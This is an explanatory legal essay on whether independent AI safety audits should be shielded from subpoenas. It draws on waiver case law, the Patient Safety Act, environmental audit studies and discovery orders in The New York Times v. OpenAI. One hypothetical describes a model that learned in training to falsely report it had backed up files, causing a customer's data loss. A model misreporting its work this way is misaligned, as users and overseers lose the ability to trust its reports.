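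AI auditors can't punish secrecy as financial auditors can, so a developer could argue that they need a privilege instead. That may justify protecting what individual engineers say to an auditor, but it is a weaker argument for protecting the whole audit. A company that hides a failed test from its auditor is probably also worried about its customers and regulators, and a privilege against subpoenas would not remove that worry. A large customer or an insurer could do more to discourage secrecy by refusing to deal with any developer without a clean audit opinion. Better access to the model would also help, because an auditor who can run the tests has less need to ask the developer for the results.

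## The Qwest case and privileged papers shown to outsiders

An AI auditor may want to read papers that really are privileged, such as a memo from a developer's lawyers on why a training run went wrong. A developer that shows the memo to an outsider usually loses the privilege against everyone, which lawyers call waiver. Companies have often asked courts to accept "selective waiver", which would let a company show a privileged paper to one outsider, such as a regulator, and still withhold it from others. Nearly every federal appeals court that has considered the idea has rejected it.

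### The 220,000 pages in *Qwest*

In 2002 the SEC and then the Justice Department began investigating the telephone company Qwest. Qwest gave them more than 220,000 pages covered by attorney-client privilege or work-product protection and withheld another 390,000. Both agencies agreed in writing to keep the pages confidential and not to argue that Qwest had waived its protections. But either agency could disclose the pages if it decided that the law required disclosure or that disclosure would further its work.

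Shareholders were suing Qwest over many of the same matters. Qwest had given them millions of pages but withheld the privileged papers it had shown to outsiders. A trial court ordered it to hand those over too, except for passages that revealed its lawyers' opinions about the litigation. Qwest asked the Tenth Circuit to block the order, but the appeals court refused in *In re Qwest Communications International Inc.* (2006).

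Qwest argued that companies would stop cooperating with investigators if private opponents could read the same papers. The judges replied that Qwest itself had cooperated, even though the shareholders were already suing and almost every appeals court to consider selective waiver had rejected it. Qwest said the Justice Department needed selective waiver, but the department took no position on it.

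This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Qwest withheld nearly two-thirds of its privileged pages and nobody knows how many more it would have handed over under a rule of selective waiver. Judge Boggs of the Sixth Circuit made a similar point in a 2002 dissent, arguing that if a company that shows a paper to the government must then show it to everyone, it may show it to no one, and private plaintiffs gain nothing. Qwest also had a strong reason to cooperate because it faced a criminal investigation. A developer that voluntarily invites an evaluator is under much less pressure, so its lawyers can more easily withhold privileged papers.

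The judges also found the confidentiality agreements too loose to help Qwest. The Justice Department told them that some of the papers had been evidence in a criminal trial and that prosecutors had produced papers in three criminal cases. The Department had not tried to find out which papers had reached outsiders. Qwest conceded that the widely circulated papers had lost their protection. If protection depended on how widely a paper had circulated, the agencies would decide which of Qwest's papers stayed privileged, and a judge might have to trace all 220,000 pages.

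Selective waiver also does little to encourage clients to be frank with their lawyers, and the judges thought it might even discourage them. An employee may say less to the company's lawyers if he knows the company can share his words with prosecutors without losing the privilege. An engineer might be just as wary if the developer could share his words with an evaluator on the same terms.

As for fairness, Qwest had chosen which opponents could see the papers, expecting to benefit, and knew the risk. The judges noted that in 1984 Congress had rejected the SEC's proposal for a selective-waiver rule. They left any change to Congress and the committees that draft court rules.

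The Qwest court did not decide what happens when a company shows papers to someone who is not its adversary, or under an agreement that forbids further disclosure without the company's consent. An evaluator with a strict nondisclosure agreement would fit both descriptions. Other courts have answered fairly clearly for the attorney-client privilege, and their answer is unfavorable to developers.

### The other appeals courts

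The idea of selective waiver comes from the Eighth Circuit's *Diversified Industries, Inc. v. Meredith* (1978). Diversified had given the SEC a memo and a report by its lawyers in response to a subpoena. In a single paragraph, the Eighth Circuit held that this was only a "limited waiver", so Diversified could still withhold the privileged material from its opponent in a civil suit. The court reasoned that companies might otherwise stop hiring independent lawyers to investigate them.

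No other appeals court has adopted this rule for the attorney-client privilege. The Ninth Circuit rejected it in 2012, after *Qwest*, and held that showing privileged communications to the government waives the privilege "as to the world at large", as quoted by the law firm K&L Gates. Even the Eighth Circuit declined to extend its rule to ordinary work product, holding in 1988 that Chrysler had lost that protection for a computer tape by giving the tape to its opponents in a civil case, despite a confidentiality agreement. The Fourth Circuit lets a company keep protection for its lawyers' opinions after showing them to the government, but not for other work product.

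MIT lost both protections by showing papers to a government auditor. In 1993 the IRS began checking whether MIT still qualified for its tax exemption, and asked for the university's legal bills and the minutes of certain meetings. MIT blacked out the parts it considered protected. It had already given the same bills, and perhaps the minutes, to the Defense Contract Audit Agency, which checks that military contractors don't overcharge. The agency refused to pass them on without MIT's consent, so the IRS demanded them from MIT.

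Boudin (1997), in *United States of America v. Massachusetts Institute of Technology*, wrote for the First Circuit that a client can share privileged communications only within a small "magic circle", which includes secretaries, interpreters and the lawyers of a cooperating co-defendant. Sharing them with anyone else ends the privilege, even if the client reasonably expected that person to keep quiet. MIT lost the privilege even though the audit agency kept quiet.

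MIT argued that it shared a common interest with the agency in the proper auditing of its contracts. A developer could make the same argument about its evaluator, since both want the model to be safe. Boudin answered that the common-interest exception is for people working together on a lawsuit or certain other legal matters. MIT also argued that it had no real choice, because military contractors have to let the agency see their books, but Boudin replied that MIT had chosen to become a contractor. A developer that must show papers to an auditor because it signed a voluntary commitment would probably get the same answer.

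MIT had the burden of proving that it had withheld the minutes from the audit agency. It could not, so the court treated them as disclosed. A developer should therefore keep a list of every privileged document its evaluator has seen, especially if the evaluator's staff can search its internal files.

### Why Dow kept its work product

A company can lose the attorney-client privilege by showing a paper to almost any outsider, but it loses work-product protection only by showing the paper to an adversary or to someone likely to pass it to one. Courts usually explain the difference by the purpose of each protection. The privilege protects a confidential relationship, and sharing a paper with any outsider is inconsistent with that confidentiality. Work-product protection lets lawyers prepare a case out of their opponents' sight, which they can still do after a neutral outsider has seen the paper.

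Boudin thought this explanation might be circular. He suggested that courts end the privilege more readily than work-product protection because the privilege is absolute, while an opponent who shows enough need can overcome work-product protection. MIT lost its work-product protection too, because the audit agency was a potential adversary that might have disputed MIT's expenses.

Dow Chemical did better when it showed papers to a private auditor. In a dispute with Dow over the tax treatment of two partnerships, the government subpoenaed Dow's auditor, Deloitte, which withheld three documents. One was a memo by an accountant and an in-house lawyer, and another was a tax opinion by outside lawyers. Both came from Dow, and Deloitte had insisted on seeing them before it would give Dow a clean audit opinion. The third was Deloitte's own draft memo about a meeting with Dow and its lawyers.

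In *United States of America v. Deloitte LLP* (Sentelle, 2010), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled that Dow had not waived protection for its two documents. Deloitte might have a dispute with Dow, but not in the kind of tax case the documents concerned. Deloitte was also not a "conduit" to Dow's adversaries, because the accountants' professional code forbade it to disclose client information.

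The government objected that the code lets accountants obey valid subpoenas. Sentelle answered that a work-product claim challenges the subpoena's validity. Deloitte could refuse to comply and let Dow defend its documents in court, which is what happened. The government also cited the auditor's duty to the public and its obligation to report illegal acts. Sentelle replied that an auditor can do its job without revealing everything it reads, and that the government had identified no situation that would require Deloitte to disclose this kind of lawyer's analysis.

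This ruling is consistent with *Arthur Young* because that case concerned an auditor's own analysis, while Dow was protecting its lawyers' analysis, which was in the auditor's files. Sentelle held that Deloitte's draft memo could contain protected work product even though Deloitte wrote it during an audit. He sent the memo back for the trial judge to read in private, because it might also contain facts and other people's views. An evaluator's notes of a meeting with a developer's lawyers would also need to be sorted into protected and unprotected material.

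An AI evaluator has no professional code like the accountants', so the developer would have to rely on a contract. The D.C. Circuit has held that promising confidentiality "to the extent possible" or merely promising notice before disclosure is too weak. The contract should forbid disclosure outright and require the evaluator to resist a subpoena long enough for the developer to assert its protection.

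Not every court would follow Sentelle. A year earlier, the First Circuit had held in *Textron* that a company's own tax accrual workpapers were not work product, because the company had prepared them to support its accounts rather than for use in litigation. A developer whose lawyers write a memo mainly to satisfy an evaluator could lose on that ground before the court considered waiver.

### Bank supervisors and Rule 502

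Congress has accepted selective waiver for banks. A provision it added later in 2006 to the U.S. Code's *Regulations governing insured depository institutions* lets anyone who gives information to a bank supervisor as part of its supervision keep any existing privilege against everyone else. The provision covers federal, state and foreign bank supervisors, and since 2012 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. It doesn't create new privileges, so a bank's ordinary loan records are no harder to subpoena than before.

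Some states have similar rules for particular industries. According to the Tenth Circuit, they most often apply to companies' audits of their own environmental compliance and to reports to insurance commissioners. A law for AI could copy the bank provision almost word for word, but legislators would have to decide who counts as a supervisor, since the banking list includes neither the FTC nor private evaluators.

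Rule 502 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress enacted in 2008, deals with waiver more generally. Lawyers had feared that if they accidentally disclosed one privileged paper, a court would make them hand over everything on the same subject. The rule limits that risk for disclosures made in federal proceedings or to federal agencies. An accidental disclosure waives nothing if the company took reasonable care to prevent it and acted promptly to correct it. If a company deliberately waives protection for one paper, its opponents can get others on the same subject only when fairness requires a court to consider them together.

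A federal judge can also order that a disclosure connected with a pending case does not waive any privilege or protection, and that order binds every other court in the country. A private agreement to the same effect binds only the people who sign it, so a no-waiver clause in a developer's contract with an evaluator would not bind an injured user. Before a model's release, there is usually no lawsuit in which a judge could issue a no-waiver order.

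The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Minutes of the Meeting of April 12-13, 2007* include a bracketed draft clause on selective waiver, which would have let companies show papers to federal agencies without waiving protection against private parties. The final rule has no such clause, and McGuireWoods quotes the sponsor's statement that the rule gives courts no basis for letting parties agree to selective waiver. Even the draft clause would not have protected papers shown to private evaluators, since it applied only to government agencies.

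### Three papers about a training incident

Suppose a model learns during training to report that it has backed up files when it hasn't. The developer releases the model, and a customer loses its records and threatens to sue. The developer's lawyers write a memo on how strong the customer's case is. They also ask an interpretability researcher to find out what happens inside the model when it makes a false report. The developer gives an independent evaluator the memo, the researcher's result and the original incident log under a strict confidentiality agreement.

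| Item | Protection before | After the evaluator sees it | If the developer also gives it to the FTC during an investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' memo | Privilege and work product | Privilege lost against everyone; work product probably survives against the customer and regulators | Both lost in most courts, except perhaps for the lawyers' opinions |
| Interpretability result for the lawyers | Work product; perhaps privilege | Any privilege probably lost; work product probably survives | Both probably lost |
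| Incident log | Trade secrecy | Still a trade secret, and a court can still order its disclosure | The same, if the agency keeps it confidential |

The log was never privileged because it was a record of events, so the developer had no privilege to lose. The interpretability result would not be privileged either if the developer's safety team had produced it in routine research.

The memo remains partly protected only because the lawyers expected a lawsuit when they wrote it. If they had been advising on whether the developer had to report the incident to a state agency, with no lawsuit expected, the memo would have had only attorney-client privilege. Showing it to the evaluator would then have left it with no protection from a subpoena, and the customer could have demanded it from either the developer or the evaluator.

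A testing body that belongs to a government agency with power to sue the developer would resemble the audit agency in the MIT case, and the memo would probably lose both protections. A private evaluator that may publish or report whatever it finds could count as a conduit to an adversary. The contract can avoid this by letting the evaluator publish its own test results and warn of dangers, but barring it from revealing the lawyers' analysis.

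In most cases the evaluator doesn't need the memo, because it can learn from the log, the model and the engineers what the model did, when the engineers noticed and whether the repair worked. The developer could ask an engineer to write a fresh account of the incident for the evaluator. The customer might later obtain that account, but not the lawyers' analysis.

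## The US Patient Safety Act, which grants both protections

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 makes the accident reports that hospital staff write for outside safety advisers both privileged and confidential, and the hospital doesn't need to involve a lawyer. An AI engineer who writes a similar report for an outside evaluator has to assume that a plaintiff may read it one day, while a nurse reporting to her hospital's advisers often doesn't. The Act is probably the closest US law comes to a ready-made model for protecting AI audits.

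Congress passed the act in response to a report by the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health. The institute estimated that medical errors killed up to 98,000 Americans a year, and it attributed most of the errors to faulty systems rather than reckless staff. Hospitals could have learned from one another's mistakes, but they feared that whatever they wrote down would be used against them in a malpractice suit.

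### How a report becomes protected

A hospital first signs a contract with a patient safety organization, an outside body that collects and analyzes reports of errors. The organization must certify to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) that its main activity is improving patient safety and that it has qualified staff. It must also have contracts with more than one provider. Insurers, regulators and accreditors cannot serve as patient safety organizations.

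The hospital then sets up an internal system for gathering reports. A report that a nurse enters there for the patient safety organization becomes "patient safety work product" if it could help improve care and the hospital sends it to the organization. The organization's own analysis and the hospital's deliberations within the system also count.

Title 42 of the U.S. Code, *The Public Health and Welfare*, sets out privilege and confidentiality in separate clauses. The privilege stops courts and agencies from demanding patient safety work product or admitting it as evidence, and exempts it from freedom-of-information requests. The confidentiality clause forbids anyone to disclose the work product. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses it in identifiable form faces a penalty of up to $10,000 for each act. The main exceptions affect the two protections differently.

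| Permitted disclosure | What happens to the two protections |
|---|---|
| To the police, if the person disclosing it reasonably believes they need it to enforce the criminal law | Both continue |
| To the hospital's accreditor, or to the Food and Drug Administration about a product it regulates | Both continue |
| In a criminal case, after a judge reads it in private and finds that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere | Confidentiality ends; the privilege continues outside that case |
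| With the consent of every provider it identifies | Both continue |
| After someone has removed the identifying details | Both end for that version |

The rule on the police resembles the one in *Purcell*, where the lawyer could warn of the arson but prosecutors could not automatically make him testify. The rule on accreditors is a form of selective waiver, which the Tenth Circuit refused to give Qwest.

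The Act also protects those who take part. A hospital may not punish an employee for reporting in good faith. A plaintiff usually can't compel the safety organization to hand over information that is reasonably available from someone else, even if that information is unprotected. With the same protection, an AI evaluator could refer most plaintiffs to the developer for the information they want.

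However, the Act, like the accountants' code, has no exception written for warning people in danger. A safety organization can discuss a hazard with the hospital, but it has no general permission to release its analysis to the public.

The privilege does not cover medical records, billing and discharge information, or "any other original patient or provider record". It also excludes anything the hospital collects or keeps separately from the reporting system. Sending a copy to the safety organization doesn't make any of this material privileged, just as the taxpayers in *Fisher* could not protect their accountants' papers by giving them to a lawyer.

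### Reports that state law requires

Hospitals soon tested how much information they could protect by choosing where to file it. Luvetta Goff died after complications in spine surgery at the University of Kentucky Hospital in January 2011. A surgical nurse entered a report that day in an electronic system that sent its contents to the hospital's safety organization every 45 days. Goff's estate sued the surgeons and asked for the report, and the surgeons claimed the Act's privilege. But Kentucky requires hospitals to keep incident reports, and this hospital kept them only in that system.

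In the Kentucky Supreme Court's *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), the lead opinion concluded that information the state requires a hospital to record can't become privileged because of where the hospital stores it. The trial judge would have to read the report in private and separate that information from anything the Act protected. Two dissenting justices agreed that the estate was entitled to the information, but thought it should come from the hospital's ordinary records. They feared that hospitals would stop taking part in the protected system if judges could search it.

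Two years later, the Kentucky Supreme Court reached a compromise in *Baptist Health Richmond, Inc. v. Clouse* (2016). A judge has no reason to look inside the protected system unless a hospital has failed to keep the records the state requires. In that case, the judge can look there and release whatever those records would normally contain. By then HHS had warned that some hospitals were keeping required records only in the protected system. Others appeared to put a copy there, destroy the original and claim that the copy was privileged.

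Florida's highest court went further in a dispute over the hospital records of a patient named Marie Charles. A provision of the state's constitution known as Amendment 7 gives patients access to records of "adverse medical incidents". The hospital argued that the federal Act overrode this provision. The five-justice majority disagreed, saying Congress did not intend the Act "to act as a shield to providers" (WUSF, 2017). Two justices thought the court should not have ruled, because the parties had already settled. The hospital petitioned the U.S. Supreme Court, objecting that states could now override Congress's definition of what the Act protects (Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida, 2017). The Court declined to hear the case in October 2017, according to Baker Donelson's *Peer Review Not Protected*.

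Later rulings have been more favorable to hospitals. In *Tallahassee Memorial v. Wiles* (2022), Florida's First District Court of Appeal held that a safety event report was privileged and that the federal Act overrode Amendment 7, though it asked the state's supreme court to consider the question. Jackson Kelly's *Kentucky Supreme Court Peer Review Privilege Decision re Hospital Root Cause Analysis* describes a ruling that protected a hospital's analysis of what caused a patient's fall. The hospital had prepared the analysis for its safety organization and sent it there.

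Under Kentucky's approach, an AI developer could not use an audit to hide anything that another law required it to record. A legislature could therefore decide how much evidence to leave unprotected by choosing which records developers must keep.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

Aviation has encouraged reporting since 1976 without relying mainly on privilege. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics report their mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system because people might not trust the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend their licenses. NASA removes the names before adding a report to its database. The FAA promises not to use the reports to punish anyone, except when they involve accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of an unintentional violation some other way, it usually waives the penalty for anyone who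 reported the violation to NASA within ten days.

NASA has received more than two million reports, including roughly 100,000 a year in recent years. These numbers show that people will report when they feel safe, but they don't measure how much safer flying has become as a result. The promise also addresses a pilot's fear of losing a license, whereas an AI developer worries more about lawsuits. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but a report about an unreleased frontier model could come from only a few companies, and a rival could probably guess which one.

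Airlines also run their own reporting programs, and federal trial courts have disagreed about whether those reports are privileged. A court in Florida recognized a limited privilege in 1997 in a case about an American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia, but a court in Kentucky declined to recognize one in 2008 in a case about a crash at Lexington.

### When courts create a privilege themselves

Congress has not created a privilege for AI audits, but Rule 501 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets federal courts develop new privileges "in the light of reason and experience". The evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore proposed four conditions for recognizing a privilege: the people involved communicate in confidence, their relationship depends on that confidence, the community wants to foster the relationship, and disclosure would harm the relationship more than it would help courts decide cases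 correctly.

In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court created a federal privilege for psychotherapy. The family of a man shot dead by a police officer wanted the notes of her counseling sessions with a social worker. The Court reasoned that therapy depends on trust, and that without a privilege patients would not say much of what their opponents wanted to use as evidence. All 50 states already had a similar privilege. The Court also refused to let judges weigh the need for evidence in each case, because patients could not rely on a privilege that a judge might later set aside.

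A similar argument failed in *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990). After a professor who was denied tenure alleged discrimination, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission subpoenaed the confidential reviews of her work. The university argued that disclosure would make reviewers less candid. The Supreme Court unanimously refused to recognize a privilege, partly because it found this prediction speculative and partly because Congress had extended the discrimination law to universities without creating a privilege. The Federal Lawyer (2013) reports that some judges have likewise treated Congress's silence about a privilege for doctors' peer reviews as a reason not to recognize one.

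An AI auditor meets Wigmore's first condition if the contract promises confidentiality. The second is doubtful because developers already give evaluators access without a privilege. The auditor probably meets the third, since most people would want someone to check these models. The fourth depends on how much evidence the privilege would exclude. An auditor also can't point to privilege laws in 50 states, as the social worker could.

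Companies have sought a "self-critical analysis" privilege that would protect honest internal reviews of any kind. It dates to *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), in which a trial court in Washington, D.C., protected the minutes of a hospital's staff reviews. Many courts have since rejected the privilege or applied it narrowly. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit ordered a cruise line to give an injured seaman the minutes of its safety committee. The judges thought that companies already have many reasons to carry out routine safety reviews, including avoiding lawsuits. The same reasoning would apply directly to the tests a developer runs before releasing a model.

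Legislatures have been more willing than courts to protect environmental audits. According to a law-firm article on FindLaw, courts have rarely applied the privilege to audits of a company's compliance with the law. But *Privilege by Design* (Hester, 2022) counts 27 states that have passed statutes giving environmental audits a privilege, immunity from penalties or both, though a few later repealed them or let them expire. Hester argues that federal courts could now recognize a limited privilege themselves. He has worked on disputes over such privileges, and concedes that nobody has comprehensive data on whether they improve behavior.

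### Does protection make people more candid?

The state laws let researchers compare companies that have a privilege with companies that don't. In 1998 the National Conference of State Legislatures published a survey of environmental managers at 988 factories in more than 30 states. *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws* (Stoner and Miller, 1999) reports the results. A "policy" here is a promise of leniency that state officials make without a statute.

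| What the state had | Factories auditing four years earlier | Factories auditing when surveyed | Auditing factories that had ever disclosed a violation they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege and immunity law | 74% | 78% | 28% |
| Audit policy | 76% | 82% | 29% |
| Neither | 73% | 80% | 29% |

None of the differences between kinds of state was statistically significant. In states with a law, 62% of the managers who knew about it said it had not affected their audit program. Nine in ten factories that audited said a very important reason was to find violations before an inspector did.

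The survey has weaknesses. Only 41% of the factories approached took part, and companies with something to hide may have been less willing to answer. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which opposed these laws, paid for the study, although it didn't design the questions or write the report. Stoner and Miller were EPA officials. More importantly, the survey counted audits but didn't measure how frank they were, and the argument for a privilege is about frankness.

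Guerrero and Innes (2008), in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, studied pollution instead. Using data on 93 industries across the 50 states from 1989 to 2003, they compared toxic emissions before and after states changed their laws, allowing for factors such as the size of each industry. A privilege reduced emissions by about 15.7% of the average in one model and 8.1% in another. Complete immunity from penalties raised them by 11.7% and 4.5%. Guerrero and Innes (2013), in *Self-Policing Statutes*, again found that privilege tends to reduce pollution.

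This is the best evidence for a privilege, but it is indirect. The economists did not observe any audits, and the emissions figures came from the factories' own reports. They also assumed that states had not passed the laws in response to trends in pollution. The two effects are hard to separate, because 20 of the 22 states with complete immunity also had a privilege, and only four states had a privilege without any immunity law. When the estimates are added together, a state with both would have reduced emissions by only about 4% in either model.

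The Patient Safety Act has a poor record so far. *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), concludes that the program "has fallen short" of its national aims. Over half of acute care hospitals worked with a safety organization in 2019, and nearly all of those found it valuable. But 27% of hospitalized Medicare patients suffered harm in 2008, when the organizations began work, and 25% did in 2018. In 2022 only three of the 44 organizations known to work with hospitals sent data to the national database. It received 200,110 reports, whereas a single organization collects about 500,000 a year.

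Privilege doesn't fully explain this. The database accepts only one format, and HHS OIG had found that 31 of 74 organizations didn't use it. Hospitals also can't report harm they haven't noticed, with or without privilege. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, their systems missed about half of the cases in which patients came to harm.

The inspector general's staff also heard that conflicting court rulings had left some hospitals unwilling to report, because they doubted that courts would uphold the privilege. That fits the warning in *Jaffee* about uncertain promises. But the staff interviewed only four hospitals and five safety organizations, and hospitals that want stronger protection have a reason to say this.

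### A draft for AI audits

A statute for AI audits could borrow the Act's structure and protect less. In plain words, it might provide that:

1. No court or agency may demand an auditor's written analysis, or the candid assessments that a developer's staff write for the auditor, or admit them as evidence.
2. The auditor and its staff may not disclose this material outside the audit, and face fines if they do. Sharing it with the regulator waives nothing.
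3. Weights, training data, logs, raw reasoning text, test results and the facts of any incident stay open to subpoena, and so does any record that another law requires. Giving the auditor a copy changes nothing, and staff must still testify about what they know.
4. The developer must keep an ordinary record of every serious incident and preserve the version of the model involved. If it doesn't, a judge may search the protected papers for what is missing.
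5. The auditor may warn the developer, the authorities and people in danger. The privilege does not cover these warnings, the developer's replies or an audit used to commit fraud.
6. The privilege expires after five years unless the legislature renews it.

The first provision is deliberately narrower than the Patient Safety Act, which can also protect the data behind an analysis. A Kentucky appeals court limited the Act to "self-examining analysis", but the state's supreme court reversed the decision because Congress had not put that limit in the Act. A legislature could write such a limit into an AI law. The privilege would cover more than the one Congress gave the accounting regulator's inspections, because it would apply to the audit itself. The auditor would still publish its conclusions.

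The expiry date would give researchers time to find out whether the privilege works. Hester proposes a field experiment for environmental audits, and a regulator could run a similar one for AI. The regulator could offer the privilege to only some developers at first and have independent reviewers compare how many serious problems each group's staff disclosed to auditors. The results would be rough because there are so few large developers, but they would be more direct than most of the evidence courts have had.

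### What injured people would lose

Suppose a medical chatbot tells a diabetic man to take ten times the right dose of insulin, and he dies. Months earlier, an engineer had written to the auditor that the model sometimes misread units and that the company had decided to release it anyway. Under this draft, the man's family could get the model, the chat log and the failed tests, and could question the engineer under oath, but they could not get the engineer's message to the auditor.

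That message might decide the case, because it shows plainly that the company knew of the danger. By the trial, the engineer may have forgotten the details or moved to another company. The family never agreed to give up this evidence, and they get nothing in return except the hope that other people will be safer.

In a 2012 Illinois case, which the Kentucky Supreme Court discussed in *Tibbs*, the state's regulator sought Walgreens' reports of medication errors by three of its pharmacists. Walgreens swore that its only reports were the ones it had sent to its safety organization. The court held that these were privileged, and it identified no state law that required the company to keep others. AI developers have few legal duties to record their mistakes, so a privilege without the fourth provision could shield the only written account of an accident from disclosure.

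A permanent privilege would probably deprive injured people of evidence in exchange for a benefit that nobody has convincingly shown. A developer would reply, following the reasoning in *Jaffee*, that without the privilege the engineer would never have written the message, so the family loses nothing. That may be true of some engineers, but engineers have to tell their colleagues about defects to fix them, and the factory survey gives little reason to think that companies stop looking for problems when they lack a privilege.

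Legislators could instead reward candor with lower penalties, as the EPA does. It generally waives the punitive part of a fine when a company finds a violation in its own audit, reports it promptly and corrects it. In 1996 the agency wrote to 22 small steel mills offering these terms and announcing inspections for the following year, and 12 disclosed violations. This approach costs the government some fine revenue but doesn't deprive injured people of evidence. However, it doesn't ease companies' fear of private lawsuits, and they may disclose mostly small problems. *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing* cites a study by Pfaff and Sanchirico, who found that over 90% of the violations companies disclosed under the EPA's policy concerned reporting and recordkeeping.

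## Inspection of training data by court order in The New York Times v. OpenAI

Courts already make AI developers show secret material to outsiders, and they need no special privilege or new statute to do so. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to build ChatGPT. Other newspapers and several groups of authors brought similar cases, and a federal court in Manhattan now handles many of them together. To prove copying, the plaintiffs needed to see what OpenAI had trained its models on.

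### Why a trade secret is not exempt

According to Fisher Phillips' *Protective Orders* (2011), each side in a federal lawsuit can demand any relevant, unprivileged material, including trade secrets. But Rule 26(c)(1)(G) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge, for good cause, order that a trade secret stay hidden or that the other side see it only in a specified way. Judges usually choose the second option and issue a protective order.

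A trade secret can keep its commercial value if a few people see it and none of them may use it in business. Absolute protection from disclosure would let a company defeat a lawsuit by calling the evidence secret. If OpenAI could have withheld its training data as a trade secret, no author could have checked what was in it.

The party that wants secrecy has to justify it. The Federal Judicial Center's *Confidential Discovery*, a guide to protective orders, quotes appeals courts that require that party to show specific harm for each document. In practice, the parties often agree on an order that lets each side mark its own papers confidential and leaves the other side to object. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, warns them that manufacturers commonly refuse to answer questions until an order is in place, and that an unduly strict order can help a manufacturer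 avoid full disclosure. An auditor negotiating access with an AI developer runs the same risk but cannot ask a judge to intervene.

### Who could enter, and what could leave

OpenAI first let outsiders view its training data under a 2024 agreement with a group of authors including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates. Futurism reported that the group's representatives had to work in a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a computer with no internet access. A federal magistrate judge in California adopted the agreement, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024).

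The New York orders are more detailed. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025), which Magistrate Judge Ona Wang signed in March 2025, covers source code in the authors' cases. The same court's *Stipulation and Order Re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025) covers the newspapers' inspection of post-training data that Microsoft held. Developers use such data to refine a model after its main training.

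| | Source code in the authors' cases | Microsoft's post-training data in the newspapers' cases |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | A computer with no network connection | A secured laptop in a secure room |
| Who may look | Outside lawyers and up to three outside experts | Outside lawyers, experts who sign an undertaking, and a few approved people at the newspapers |
| Entry | Five business days' notice, with names; no phones, cameras or drives | Five days' notice, photo ID and a log of arrivals and departures; no phones, cameras or drives |
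| Notes | May name functions and variables, but not copy a line of code | May record file names, counts and match scores, but not copy the data |
| What may leave | A reasonable number of printed pages, at most 50 of them consecutive | Limited excerpts, after Microsoft has had a chance to object |

Under both orders, the company may watch from outside the room, but only to check that nobody is copying. Microsoft also had to provide an unmonitored room nearby with internet access, and to make a reasonable effort to let automated searches run around the clock for several days. A safety auditor would need both, since the team has to discuss what to try next without the developer listening, and some tests take days. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, another case brought by authors, the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2025) describes a similar secure room and offline computer.

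The authors' lawyers must also investigate each expert before showing them the most sensitive material. The expert must not have worked for OpenAI or a "direct competitor", or have advised a competitor. The order defines a competitor as any company that develops AI models, tools or services to sell or offer to the public. Lawyers can propose an expert who fails this test, but they must name the person and explain the problem. OpenAI then has ten days to ask the judge to block the choice.

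In the newspapers' cases, the defendants also worried about people who might use the secrets in business or journalism. The court's *Stipulation and Order Regarding Protective Order* (2025) lets each side name up to five in-house lawyers to see the other's most sensitive papers, if they have no part in "Competitive or Editorial Decision-Making". Microsoft nevertheless agreed to let the Times's publisher, A.G. Sulzberger, and three named colleagues see its most sensitive papers, except those about licensing deals.

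### The erased searches

In November 2024, the newspapers' lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally erased evidence from their inspection. The lawyers had spent over 150 hours searching OpenAI's training data, according to The Verge's *OpenAI accidentally erases potential evidence in training data lawsuit* (2024). OpenAI disputed their account. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the company says that the Times had asked for a change to one of the machines, and that this change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive where the lawyers should not have been saving their searches. It says that no data was lost and that the lawyers only had to run the searches again.

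Even by OpenAI's account, the plaintiffs' lawyers had to repeat work because they had stored it on OpenAI's machine. An auditor should be able to save its results where the developer can't alter them, and the developer should log every change it makes to the machines the auditor uses.

The newspapers also wanted to query the models. OpenAI capped the number of queries and charged retail prices for additional ones, according to Best of AI's *OpenAI accused of trying to profit off AI model inspection in court* (2024), a summary of an Ars Technica report. A developer that can charge for queries can limit how thoroughly a small evaluator tests its model, even if it never refuses access.

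### The fight over 20 million conversations

The newspapers also wanted users' conversations, to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. In May 2025, Wang's *Order* required OpenAI to preserve its output logs, including chats that users had deleted. That duty ended on September 26, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025).

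The two sides then negotiated the size of a sample. According to OpenAI's December 2025 objection, the newspapers first proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million, and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. But OpenAI had expected to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations, while the newspapers wanted the whole sample.

OpenAI proposed to find copied passages by searching for strings of words that matched the articles. Software would sort the remaining conversations by type of use, so that the newspapers could count each type without reading the text. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations in November 2025, and declined to reconsider in December. Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on January 5, 2026, writing that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against relevance, as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI must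 produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). OpenAI's method was less intrusive, but no case law requires a court to order the least burdensome discovery possible, according to The AI Report's *Federal Judge Orders OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*.

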